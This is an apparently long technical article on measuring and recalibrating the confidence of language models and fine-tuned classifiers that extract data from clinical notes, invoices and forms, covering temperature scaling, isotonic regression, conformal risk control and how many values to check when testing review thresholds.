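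Newer models may vary too little for repeated runs to help estimate confidence. When GPT-5.2 labelled biomedical files in *All Models are Wrong, Some are Annotated*, about 4.6% of files got different labels across repeated runs. Agreement between runs was 95.3% for files that human annotators had labelled with high confidence and 94.4% for the others, so repetition barely separated clear cases from doubtful ones. Comparing GPT-5.2 with a smaller model separated them better, with 90.3% agreement on the high-confidence files and 79.7% on the rest. The annotators' confidence is a reasonable sign of how difficult a file is, but it doesn't measure whether GPT-5.2 was right.

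A second model helps because it often makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1-70B repeatedly gave that answer too in only 9.6% of cases. However, Ding found signs that GPT and Claude models share some of their confident errors. A second model also can't recover a dose that is illegible in the only copy of a document.

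### Two different readings of an invoice

Asking the same model in a different way is cheaper than using a second model. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Nitesh Kumar of Perfios Software Solutions had GPT-4o read each invoice twice. The first prompt asked for the value of each field, which pushes the model to fill in a value even if the invoice doesn't contain one. The second prompt asked it to scan the whole invoice and list the values it found, which makes the model less likely to invent values but more likely to miss inconspicuous ones.

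The same approach could work on the clinical note. If a form has a field for the patient's age at the onset of chest pain, a model might fill in "52", the only age in the note. A second prompt to list the facts in the note would more likely produce "father, heart attack, 52". The two answers conflict, so the first value needs checking. Running the first prompt five times might not have revealed the problem, because every run could have returned "52".

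Kumar trained a set of decision trees to predict from 40 measurements whether each field was correct. Some measurements describe the token probabilities in both readings, and others compare the two extracted values. Most of the rest come from the scan, including its sharpness, the position of the value on the page, and how well the value matches the text that optical character recognition (OCR) software extracts from the image.

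The study used 1,339 fields, of which about 73% were correct. Kumar trained the estimator on 1,072 of them and tested it on the other 267:

| Source of confidence | Training | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | none | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Stated confidence | none | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement among five answers | none | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Agreement between the two readings | 1,072 fields | 0.828 | 0.207 |
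| Token probabilities and entropy, both readings | 1,072 fields | 0.880 | 0.180 |
| OCR evidence | 1,072 fields | 0.896 | 0.197 |
| Everything except the second reading | 1,072 fields | 0.911 | 0.184 |
| Everything | 1,072 fields | 0.928 | 0.199 |

The mean log-probability was hardly better calibrated than a system that gave every field a confidence of 1, which would have an ECE of about 0.27. Agreement among five answers had by far the lowest ECE, but it ranked fields only slightly better than the other two simple scores. The full estimator ranked fields best but was poorly calibrated. Isotonic regression, a form of recalibration, lowered its ECE to 0.034 and left its AUROC almost unchanged at 0.926.

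### Were the scans to blame?

Kumar attributes the weakness of token probabilities mainly to unreadable scans. Bad scans surely contribute, but the fifth row of the table suggests that they are not the only cause. In that row, an estimator that relied on token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.880, which would be unlikely if those probabilities contained little information about the errors.

Part of the weakness therefore comes from taking a plain mean, which can hide one doubtful token among many certain ones, as in the "hydralazine" example. For both readings, the trained estimator also used the lowest token probability, the variation between tokens, and the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

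Every trained estimator also used the type of field, such as a date or free text, and learned from 1,072 labelled examples, while the simple scores used no labelled examples. The results don't show how much each of these differences contributed to the rise from 0.705 to 0.880. A fairer test would train one estimator on the mean log-probability and the field type, and compare it with another that also had the lowest probability and the entropy.

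The test set is too small to confirm small differences between methods. About 71 of its 267 fields were wrong, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a margin of error of roughly 0.06 either way, and one near 0.9 has a margin of about 0.04. The gap between the mean log-probability and the estimator trained on token probabilities is much too large to be chance. But OCR evidence beat that estimator by only 0.016, which is weak support for the claim that the document matters more than the model's uncertainty. The true margins are probably wider, because errors tend to cluster in the same invoices.

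Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy after accepting the most confident 80% of fields, but this can't be right as stated. Only about 73% of all fields were correct, so even a perfect ranking would give at most 92% accuracy on the accepted fields. The 99.1% may describe a smaller group of fields.

Without retraining, the estimator had an AUROC of 0.858 on 828 fields from shop receipts, a different kind of document. Kumar, who designed the method, ran both tests on GPT-4o, an older model. Someone outside Perfios would need to repeat them on more documents before a hospital could rely on the numbers.

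### Checking values against the source

Kumar's method needs labelled fields, but a developer can check a value against its source without labels. The simplest check is whether the value appears in the document. This catches many invented drug names, but it would miss the father's heart attack being assigned to the patient, because both "heart attack" and "patient" could easily appear in a full note.

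Another option is to send the document and the finished output to a checking model. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* does this with five different prompts. Some ask for a score for the whole record, some for a score for each field, and others for a list of suspicious fields. For the prompts that ask for a list, each listed field gets a score of 0.1 and the rest get 0.9. The method then averages these with the other field scores.

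In tests on four datasets, this average separated right fields from wrong ones better than a single checking call or a separate call for each field. The study comes from Cleanlab, the company that developed the method, and doesn't include a comparison with repeated answers. It measures error detection, not calibration. The developers chose the values 0.1 and 0.9 by hand, so a final score of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of such fields are correct.

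P M and colleagues tested simple text matching for cases where a developer has labels. They trained an estimator on nine measurements, including how closely the value matched the OCR text, how often it appeared on the page, and how long it was. On one set of printed forms, where values appear exactly as written, the estimator was competitive with their much more complex system. At a threshold of 0.50, it accepted 87% of values, of which 84.6% were correct, while the complex system accepted 74%, of which 81.7% were correct.

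Text matching fails when the extractor changes the format of a value. In the study's main test data, matching found no match for 7.5% of fields, including more than half of the entries in one currency column. A clinical system that converts "last March" into a date would have the same problem.

### Internal states

Each layer of a language model computes a vector for every token it processes. These vectors, called internal or hidden states, contain information that may not appear in the model's answer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these states whether an answer is correct. This method requires labelled examples and access to the internal states, so it can't be used with models available only through a company's interface.

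Probes can detect some of the errors that repeated answers miss. On self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on the kind of questions they were trained on, and 0.69 to 0.79 on a different kind. Adding the internal states of a second model improved the results in every case.

However, a probe's reliability depends on its training labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to predict how often 20 sampled answers would contradict a claim, so that users would not have to generate the samples. Rejecting the 20% of claims that the probe rated most uncertain lowered the share that people judged false from 18.6% to 10.5%. But when all 20 samples repeat the same error, the training data labels the claim as certain, so the probe learns to rate such errors as certain too.

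VERDICT, a system by P M and colleagues at Quantiphi, estimates confidence without access to the internal states of the commercial model that extracts the values, Gemini 3 Flash. A small open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-4B, receives the page and the extracted values, and marks where on the page each value came from. A separate estimator then uses Qwen's internal states to give two confidence scores, one for the value and one for the marked location, which the study calls "evidence". The scores can differ because a value can be right while its marked location is wrong.

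P M and colleagues trained the estimator on about 75,000 labelled fields and tested it on about 15,000 others from the same sources. The AUROC for value confidence was 0.730 with Qwen's token probabilities alone and 0.914 with its internal states. Those token probabilities were for the coordinates that Qwen wrote, not the values that Gemini extracted, so the comparison doesn't show that internal states work better than the extractor's own token probabilities.

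Qwen's internal states also held more information about whether a value was correct than its direct answers did. When the researchers asked Qwen whether each value was correct, its yes-or-no replies were right 69.1% of the time. Always answering yes would have been right 60% of the time. An estimator trained on the internal states behind those replies had an AUROC of 0.929.

Much of this performance disappeared on new types of form. The table shows the AUROC with token probabilities alone, followed by the AUROC with internal states. The fine-tuned version of Qwen had extra training in marking locations:

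| Confidence in | Same sources | Shareholding notices | Foreign-agent registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, original Qwen | 0.730 → 0.914 | 0.451 → 0.543 | 0.690 → 0.795 |
| Value, fine-tuned Qwen | 0.793 → 0.924 | 0.531 → 0.591 | 0.699 → 0.814 |
| Location, fine-tuned Qwen | 0.759 → 0.861 | 0.644 → 0.598 | 0.714 → 0.697 |

Internal states made the ranking worse on both new forms for locations marked by the fine-tuned model. They still helped for values, but on the shareholding notices the result was not far above chance. They also helped with the original Qwen's locations, but that model found so few of the right places on the notices that those scores were of little use. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the extractor led to a similar decline on the new forms.

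Calibration also got worse. With the fine-tuned Qwen and all the available measurements, the system accepted 34% of the values on the shareholding notices at a confidence threshold of 0.90, and only 81.9% of those were correct. On the registration forms, confidence scores from the original Qwen's internal states had an ECE of 0.512. Since 86.4% of the values were correct, overconfidence could account for at most 0.136 of that error, and most of it was underconfidence. A new type of document can therefore make the system overconfident or underconfident.

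On the shareholding notices, the internal states still contained the information needed to tell right locations from wrong ones, but in a different pattern from the original documents. A simple classifier trained on the original documents had an AUROC of 0.493 on the notices, while one trained on the notices themselves reached 0.911 from the same layer.

Further training on a small number of new labels substantially improved the confidence scores for locations. Training on 117 labelled fields from ten shareholding notices raised the AUROC from 0.641 to 0.905. On the registration forms, training on 124 fields from 50 documents raised it from 0.675 to 0.829.

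Confidence in the values, which matters more for a database, improved from 0.605 to 0.799 on the notices but fell from 0.841 to 0.745 on the registrations. Even with 358 labelled fields, it recovered only to 0.769. One likely reason is that few of the registration values were wrong, so 124 fields would have contained only about 17 errors to learn from. A hospital with an accurate extractor would likewise need to label many more fields to collect enough errors.

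## Recalibration and thresholds for human review

Recalibration can correct a model's confidence scores without changing the model. It uses labelled examples to fit a rule that turns each original score into a new one, and it works on token probabilities, stated confidence or any other score. A hospital still has to choose a threshold for accepting extracted values without review, and to check that the accepted values are accurate enough.

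### Temperature scaling

The simplest rule has one adjustable number. Temperature scaling divides the raw score *z*ₖ of each label *k* by a number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax:

confidence = maxₖ exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. The developer picks the temperature that maximizes the total log-probability of the correct labels for the calibration examples. The label with the highest raw score still gets the highest probability, so accuracy doesn't change.

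With two labels, the rule divides the log-odds by *T*. If *p* is the original confidence and *q* the new one,

ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / *T*

Suppose a model labels a patient's chest pain "absent" rather than "present" with a confidence of 0.98. The odds are 49 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 3.89. Dividing this by a temperature of 2.8 gives 1.39, which converts back to a confidence of about 0.80. The same temperature lowers a confidence of 0.90 to 0.69 and one of 0.60 to 0.54.

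In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that temperature scaling worked surprisingly well. It reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.165 to 0.013 for one image classifier with 100 classes, and from 0.080 to 0.041 for a network that sorted news articles into 20 topics. More flexible recalibration rules usually did no better on images and did about equally well on text.

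A single temperature can't correct every kind of error. With two labels, temperature scaling never moves a confidence across 0.5, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number doesn't change their sign. If a model is right only 30% of the time when its confidence is 0.98, even a very high temperature lowers that confidence only to slightly above 0.5.

### Isotonic and beta calibration

Isotonic regression doesn't assume any formula. It looks for the non-decreasing step function that brings the new scores as close as possible to the outcomes, measured by squared error. Suppose people have checked 100 extracted drugs:

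| Original confidence | Drugs | Correct | Share correct | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Drugs scored 0.95 were correct less often than drugs scored 0.90. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing function, so it merges the two groups and gives both their combined accuracy, 44/60 or 0.73. The method's flexibility requires more labels, because each step of the function depends only on the items within it. In the image example from Guo and colleagues, isotonic regression lowered ECE only to 0.050.

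Beta calibration is a compromise with three adjustable numbers:

ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *a* ln *p* − *b* ln(1 − *p*) + *c*

If *a* and *b* are equal, the rule becomes Platt scaling, an older method, applied to the log-odds. If *c* is also zero, it becomes temperature scaling with *T* = 1/*a*. A nonzero *c* can move scores across 0.5. For example, with *a* and *b* at 0.5 and *c* at −1, a confidence of 0.98 becomes 0.72 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.31. When *a* and *b* differ, the rule can correct scores near 1 more strongly than scores near 0, or the reverse.

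### What recalibration cannot repair

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, and neither does beta calibration if its parameters *a* and *b* are positive. These methods can correct the level of confidence but can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than the original scores did.

In the study of cancer treatment histories described earlier, *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection*, physicians who started with the model's least confident cases had to review 62.2% of patients to bring the remaining error down to 5%. With a perfect order, they would have needed to review only 29.8%. Recalibrating the model's confidence with an order-preserving rule would leave the 62.2% unchanged, because physicians would still review the patients in the same order.

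Isotonic regression can make ranking slightly worse by creating ties. On the receipts in *Beyond Logprobs*, it cut ECE from 0.237 to 0.029 but lowered AUROC from 0.858 to 0.839. Temperature scaling can also reorder items when there are three or more labels. For example, if one item has label probabilities of 0.72, 0.14 and 0.14, and another has 0.70, 0.30 and 0, a temperature of 2 changes their top probabilities to 0.53 and 0.60, which reverses their order.

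Recalibration also changes which items pass a fixed threshold. The original scores on the receipts were mostly too low. The recalibrated scores were much better calibrated, but nearly all fields now passed the old threshold of 0.5. The share of accepted fields that were correct therefore fell from 95.4% to about 90%, barely above the 88.6% for all fields. Developers need to choose thresholds after recalibration.

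### Recalibrating predictions of patient outcomes

Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, tested recalibration on a related problem, clinical prediction, which differs from extraction because the answer is not in the text the models receive. They wrote the details and outcomes of 10, 20 or 50 patients into a prompt, then had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B predict the outcomes of 400 others. The models predicted whether patients with sepsis would die within 30 days, whether a stomach cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, and which of two types of acute leukaemia a patient had.

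The language models' raw probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, and their Brier scores were very poor. After recalibration, their Brier scores were comparable to those of the best conventional machine-learning models. But Bigan and Dufour did not recalibrate the conventional models, so it is unclear which would score better if both were recalibrated.

Beta calibration gave the best overall results. Isotonic regression created ties that slightly lowered AUROC. Platt scaling compressed the probabilities into a narrow range. On the stomach cancer and leukaemia data, it made the predictions less useful for treatment decisions than the raw probabilities.

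Bigan and Dufour needed no extra labels for the recalibration. They left out each patient in the prompt in turn, had the model predict that patient's outcome from the others, and fitted the recalibration rule to those predictions. However, a sample of ten leukaemia patients could contain only one with the rarer type, which is very little data for fitting a rule. Calibration was reasonable on average but varied substantially between training samples, so a hospital with a single small sample could easily get a bad rule.

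### Choosing a threshold

Selective acceptance means accepting the outputs a system is most confident about and sending the rest to people. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Give every extracted value a confidence score.
2. Have people check a random sample of scored values, called the calibration set.
3. Set an error target, such as 5% of accepted values.
4. Find the lowest threshold at which the error rate among the calibration values above it meets the target.
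5. Accept new values that score above the threshold and send the others for review.

The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the labelled values show how accurate the system is above each threshold. Better ranking still helps, because it lets the hospital accept more values at the same error rate.

Recalibration and review thresholds only work if new cases resemble the calibration cases. A new note template, a new department or an updated model can break that assumption, just as new types of form made VERDICT's confidence scores unreliable. A hospital can also break it by reusing labels from its normal review work for calibration, because reviewers mostly see low-confidence values and their labels contain little information about the values the system accepts.

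Even if the calibration cases resemble the new ones, the true error rate may differ from the observed rate. If 5 of 100 accepted calibration values are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. Choosing the lowest threshold that meets the error target adds a bias, because it favours thresholds where the calibration set happened to contain few errors. Shrestha and Kim chose thresholds this way for radiology reports with a target error rate of 10%, but 12% to 13% of the accepted entities were wrong.

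*DelistBench* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a similar result with records about companies leaving stock exchanges. Language models searched the web and recorded whether a company had announced its delisting by a certain date and, if so, when and why. The researchers used 600 labelled records to train an error estimator, 300 to set a threshold for a 5% error rate, and 300 to test it. For GPT-5.6 Luna, 12 of the 177 accepted test records were wrong, or 6.8%. The excess over 5% could be chance, since a true rate of 5% would produce at least 12 errors about one time in six.

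More worryingly, all 12 errors were among the 17 accepted records of companies that had announced a delisting, an error rate of 71% on the records that a user of the database would care about most. The average still looked acceptable because the other 160 accepted records, where the right answer was that there had been no announcement, contained no errors.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control adds a correction that turns the observed error into a guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, define a loss for each calibration case, which depends on the threshold and must never rise as the threshold gets stricter. If *R*(*t*) is the average loss over *n* calibration cases at threshold *t*, *B* is the largest possible loss and α is the error target, the method picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

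(*n*/(*n* + 1)) × *R*(*t*) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

The second term assigns the next case the worst possible loss. The proof also assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This formalizes the requirement that new cases resemble the calibration cases.

For extraction, a developer could set the loss to 1 if a value is both accepted and wrong, and to 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can only remove accepted errors, so this loss never rises. With 300 calibration values and a target of 5%, the condition becomes

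(accepted errors + 1) / 301 ≤ 0.05

The hospital can lower the threshold as long as it accepts no more than 14 wrong calibration values. Without the correction, it could have accepted 15.

This guarantee limits accepted errors to 5% of all extracted values, including those sent to reviewers, so the error rate among accepted values can be higher. If the hospital accepts 200 of the 300 calibration values and 14 of the accepted values are wrong, the errors make up about 4.7% of all values but 7% of the accepted ones. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets and new cases, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so a hospital with an unlucky calibration set can have an error rate above the target.

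Most hospitals would rather limit the error rate among accepted values, but that rate can rise when the threshold gets stricter. Suppose 50 values score at least 0.95 and two of them are wrong. If ten of the 50 score at least 0.99 and one of those is wrong, raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the error rate from 4% to 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the original method can fail badly in such cases.

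One suggestion is to replace each loss with the largest value it takes at any stricter threshold. This works only if the loss already nearly always falls as the threshold gets stricter. It would be far too strict for the error rate among accepted values, because a single accepted error in the calibration set would break the condition. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a milder version that makes the same adjustment to the average loss instead of to each case, but this version lacks the correction for a small calibration set.

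Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a guarantee for selective acceptance that depends on how stable the threshold is. Rank the calibration values by confidence, remove one value, choose the threshold again, and count how many places it moves. If *K* is the largest such move, the method needs an allowance of

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[*K*] / (*n* + 1)

where E[*K*] is the average of *K* over possible calibration sets. A developer can estimate it with the bootstrap.

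Suppose a system has 300 calibration values, the target is 5% and the average largest move is three places. The allowance is then about 1.9% of all values. If the system accepts 70% of values, this amounts to 2.7% of the accepted ones, so the guaranteed error rate is about 7.7% instead of 5%. Angelopoulos's final formula omits the division by the share accepted, although the definition of the loss requires it. A hospital that needs a 5% guarantee would have to aim for a lower observed rate or label more values.

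### How many accepted values to check

A hospital can avoid most of this mathematics by fixing a threshold and then testing it on newly labeled values. If 5% of the values accepted above the threshold were wrong, the chance that *n* independently chosen ones were all correct would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.051 for 58 values and 0.048 for 59. So if the hospital checks 59 accepted values and finds no errors, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

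Other targets need different numbers. With no errors, showing that the rate is below 10% takes 29 values, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. If the hospital wants to allow for a few errors, it has to check more values. For a 5% limit, these are the numbers:

| Errors allowed | Accepted values to check |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 4 | 181 |

The hospital must choose a row before it starts. If it checks 59 values, finds an error and then carries on to 93, it gives itself two chances to pass, and the confidence drops below 95%.

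The smallest test, which allows no errors in 59 values, is often a poor choice because good systems tend to fail it. A system with a true error rate of 2% would pass it only 30% of the time, but would pass the test that allows four errors in 181 values about 70% of the time.

Published checks are often too small to show that an error rate is below a 5% limit. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026), people confirmed all 49 sampled records that two automatic checks had accepted, but the true error rate could still be as high as 5.9% at 95% confidence. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, all 24 randomly chosen items were correct, which rules out only error rates above about 12%.

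*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) shows how to report a larger check. Claude Opus 4.8 screened 2,245 publications for a literature review, and people rechecked 207 of its exclusions. They found one mistake, which gives a 95% interval of 0.01% to 2.66% for the error rate. For the 1,860 exclusions that nobody rechecked, that interval corresponds to between 0 and about 50 missed publications, with nine as the best estimate.

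The formula assumes independent errors, so 59 drugs from six medication lists are not enough. With ten drugs per note and the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, the hospital would need about 218 drugs. Checking one randomly chosen accepted drug from each of 59 notes would be simpler, as long as notes with many accepted drugs don't have a very different error rate.

A language model's accuracy can vary widely between types of field, which is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each type. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a language model extracted data from ultrasound reports on endometriosis and got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, but only 77.3% of categories and 80.0% of text fields. However, separate thresholds multiply the work. A form with 20 fields would need at least 1,180 checked values to test a 5% limit on each field. A hospital could save work by testing the fields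 where an error does the most harm and always sending the least accurate fields to human reviewers. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly argues that the order of review should depend not only on the risk of an error but also on its impact, the cost of checking and whether the reviewer can fix it.

### Filtering can distort the results

Researchers who want statistics from extracted data sometimes drop the low-confidence items instead of reviewing them. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, tested this on about 4,000 sentences from minutes of the committee that sets US interest rates. GPT-5-nano rated how strongly each sentence favoured tighter monetary policy and stated its confidence. The researchers then measured how the committee's position varied with changes in consumer prices:

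| Ratings | Slope | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.0855 | 70% |
| GPT-5-nano, all sentences | 0.0477 | 64% |
| GPT-5-nano, confidence above 90 | 0.0261 | 40% |

Filtering moved the slope even further from the human result, although it should have made the ratings more reliable. Wang, Deng and Yang blame miscalibration, which may be part of the explanation. But filtering on perfectly calibrated confidence could cause the same problem, because it changes which sentences remain. If the committee expressed its reaction to prices mainly in careful, ambiguous sentences, dropping those sentences would weaken the relationship. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by calculating the slope from human ratings of only the sentences that passed the filter.

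Similarly, a medical study that keeps only the heart attacks that a model identified with high confidence may end up with mostly severe, well-documented ones. Sending uncertain cases to reviewers avoids this because those cases stay in the data.

As a remedy, Wang, Deng and Yang trained BERT on the language model's output. If GPT-5-nano gave a score with a stated confidence of 80%, BERT learned to give 80% to that score's class and to divide the remaining 20% among the others. They also tried four standard recalibration methods on the original stated confidence, each fitted on 1,000 labelled examples per dataset. These are the averages over nine datasets, where a rating counts as correct if it is close enough to the human one:

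| Method for GPT-5-nano | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, unchanged | 0.403 | 0.376 |
| BERT trained on its ratings and confidence | 0.228 | 0.248 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.251 | 0.258 |
| Platt scaling | 0.023 | 0.161 |
| Beta calibration | 0.022 | 0.161 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.162 |

The BERT remedy cut ECE by about 43%, but the remaining error was still large. Its Brier score of 0.248 is hardly better than the 0.25 that any system would get by giving every item a confidence of 0.5. Platt, beta and isotonic calibration did far better on both measures. The BERT remedy's main advantage is that it needs no human labels for training.

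Wang, Deng and Yang's figures don't support their preference for temperature scaling, which had a worse ECE and a worse Brier score than the other three recalibration methods. Its Brier scores were close to 0.25 for almost every model, which suggests that it pushed most confidence scores towards 0.5 and couldn't move them from one side of 0.5 to the other. Wang, Deng and Yang prefer it because the other methods moved nearly all the confidence scores close to the average accuracy. But Platt scaling, one of those methods, normally preserves the order of the scores, so it didn't destroy a useful ranking. More likely, the scores ended up close to the average accuracy because the stated confidence contained little information about which ratings were correct.

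### The cost of labels

Most of the work in recalibration is labelling data by hand. *Beyond Logprobs* suggests that about 165 labelled fields are enough for a new type of document, but this figure is probably a mistake. The study used five-fold cross-validation on 828 fields, which normally means fitting each rule on about 662 fields and testing it on the other 166.

If about 80% of values are correct, a hospital needs roughly 250 independent labels at least to measure that accuracy to within 5 percentage points. It can't correct the average confidence more precisely than it has measured accuracy. It then needs at least 59 more accepted values to test a threshold.

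The same labels could instead train a classifier. For a field with a few permitted values, such as assertion status, each checked output pairs a piece of text with its correct label, which is what a classifier learns from. A hospital with 1,000 such labels should compare a recalibrated prompted model with a classifier fine-tuned on the same labels. The hospital can't use all of them for training, because it also needs some to recalibrate the classifier and set its threshold. If it divided them in the same proportions as Yao and colleagues, it would have 500 for training, 250 for setting the threshold and 250 for testing.

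For entity extraction, marking each extracted drug as right or wrong is enough for recalibration and takes less work than marking every drug in a note. But those labels leave out the drugs the model missed, so they can't properly train a tagger.

Labels for a prompted model can also go out of date. When a provider replaces the model, the hospital has to refit the rule and retest the threshold. If it stored the correct values for each note, it can run the new model on the same notes and score the outputs automatically. If it stored only whether each old output was right, people will have to check any output that has changed. A classifier on the hospital's own computers stays the same until someone retrains it, although the notes it reads may still change.

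## How fine-tuned classifiers produce confidence

A fine-tuned classifier can be poorly calibrated even though it learns its probabilities from labelled examples of the exact task. The usual training method can push the probabilities too high, and developers often change the mix of training examples in ways that distort them further.

### From text to probabilities

*Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness* (Mijatović, Ursić and colleagues, 2026) used the classifier design described earlier to label summaries of medical evidence as conclusive, inconclusive or unclear. SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, turns each summary into a vector of 768 numbers, and a final layer uses that vector to calculate one score per class. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. For example, scores of 2, 0 and −1 become probabilities of 0.84, 0.11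 and 0.04.

During training, the program compares these probabilities with the correct label using a measure called cross-entropy:

loss = −ln *p*(correct label)

The loss in this example is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 3.17 if the third is. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss.

Training a classifier to minimise its loss should in principle favour good calibration because, as Guo and colleagues note, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities. If 100 identical notes were labelled "present" 70 times and "absent" 30 times, the best probability for "present" would be 0.70. But most texts appear in the training data only once, with one label, and the loss for such a text keeps falling as the probability of its label approaches 1.

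### Why the probabilities keep rising

Suppose a classifier with two labels gets every training note right, and the correct label's score is always 2 points higher than the other. Doubling the scores doesn't change any labels, but it lowers the training loss. On new notes, where the classifier is right 90% of the time, the same change does harm:

| Difference between scores | Confidence | Loss on training notes | Loss on new notes |
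|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.602 |

Accuracy on the new notes is 90% in every row, so the classifier goes from slightly underconfident to almost 10 percentage points overconfident. Softmax never gives exactly 1, so training can always reduce the loss a little further.

Guo and colleagues found that, late in the training of a 110-layer image classifier, its loss on test images rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who keeps the most accurate version of a model may therefore keep an overconfident one. Deeper and wider networks also had worse calibration. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration even when it was stronger than the setting that gave the best accuracy.

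Models with more layers can also be better calibrated. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), BERT models with at least six layers had an ECE of about 0.03, compared with 0.165 for a model with four layers.

### Changing the mix of training examples

When one label is rare, developers often balance the training data, and the classifier's probabilities then reflect the balanced data instead of the original label frequencies. In the collection that Mijatović and colleagues used, 9.7% of summaries were conclusive and 63% were unclear, but they trained on equal numbers of summaries with each label. Suppose a summary's wording is equally typical of conclusive and unclear summaries and never occurs in inconclusive ones. A classifier trained on balanced data should give "conclusive" and "unclear" a probability of 0.50 each, but only about 13% of such summaries in the full collection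 would be conclusive.

Their classifier was overconfident about "conclusive" and underconfident about "unclear", as expected from balancing. They didn't test this explanation, and the small training set may also have contributed.

Giving some training examples less weight has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues' extractor scores many stretches of text that contain nothing of interest, so they gave those stretches less weight in training. Correcting the probabilities afterwards for the reweighting cut ECE from 0.33 to 0.23 for entities and from 0.25 to 0.10 for relations, with little change in F1.

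### No label for "none of these"

Softmax probabilities add up to 1 even when none of the labels fits. Suppose a classifier for smoking status has only the labels "current smoker", "past smoker" and "non-smoker", and it receives a note that never mentions smoking. Its scores might be −5, −4 and −1. All three are low, but softmax uses only the differences between them, so "non-smoker" gets a probability of 0.94.

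In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested this with 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online messages on 20 topics. They trained BERT on 15 topics, then gave it messages from the other five. BERT could only choose among the 15 labels it was trained on, so every answer was wrong, yet it was often highly confident. Ideally, it would have given all 15 about the same probability.

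The simplest remedy is to add an "unknown" label, with training examples of notes that don't mention smoking. Entity taggers already have a similar label, the "outside" tag. The extra label may still fail on an unfamiliar kind of note that resembles none of its training examples. Another option is to give each label its own yes-or-no probability, so that all of them can be low, but they won't necessarily be low for unfamiliar text.

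### From words to whole entities

A tagger's confidence in an entity depends on how developers combine the probabilities it gives to each word's label. Suppose a tagger marks "chest" as the beginning of a medical problem with a probability of 0.95, and "pain" as inside one with a probability of 0.80. *Are Data Augmentation Methods in Named Entity Recognition Applicable for Uncertainty Estimation?* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024) multiplies such probabilities, which gives 0.76. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages them, which gives 0.875.

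If the two word probabilities, 0.95 and 0.80, are accurate, their average of 0.875 is too high an estimate of how often both tags are right. Both can't be right more often than the less certain one, so the upper limit is 0.80. An average is never below this limit, because it can't be lower than the smaller probability. Both tags must be right at least 75% of the time, because the first is wrong 5% of the time and the second 20%. The product of the two probabilities always falls within this range, but it is exact only if errors in the two tags are independent.

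Both rules also leave out the word after the entity. In "chest pain radiating to the arm", the annotators may have marked the whole phrase. If the tagger gives only a 0.70 probability that "radiating" is outside the entity, "chest pain" has at most a 70% chance of being an exact match.

Hashimoto and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder mDeBERTa separately on six genres of English text. When they tested each model on the genre it was trained on, the ECE for entities ranged from 0.115 for broadcast news to 0.312 for telephone conversations. The model trained on broadcast conversations had an ECE of 0.189 on that genre and 0.575 on web text. These figures don't show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident.

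Temperature scaling barely helped, and the expected calibration error (ECE) for broadcast conversations stayed at 0.189. One likely reason is that the temperature was chosen using the loss over all tokens, most of which are outside any entity. A hospital should instead fit its correction to the confidence and correctness of whole entities.

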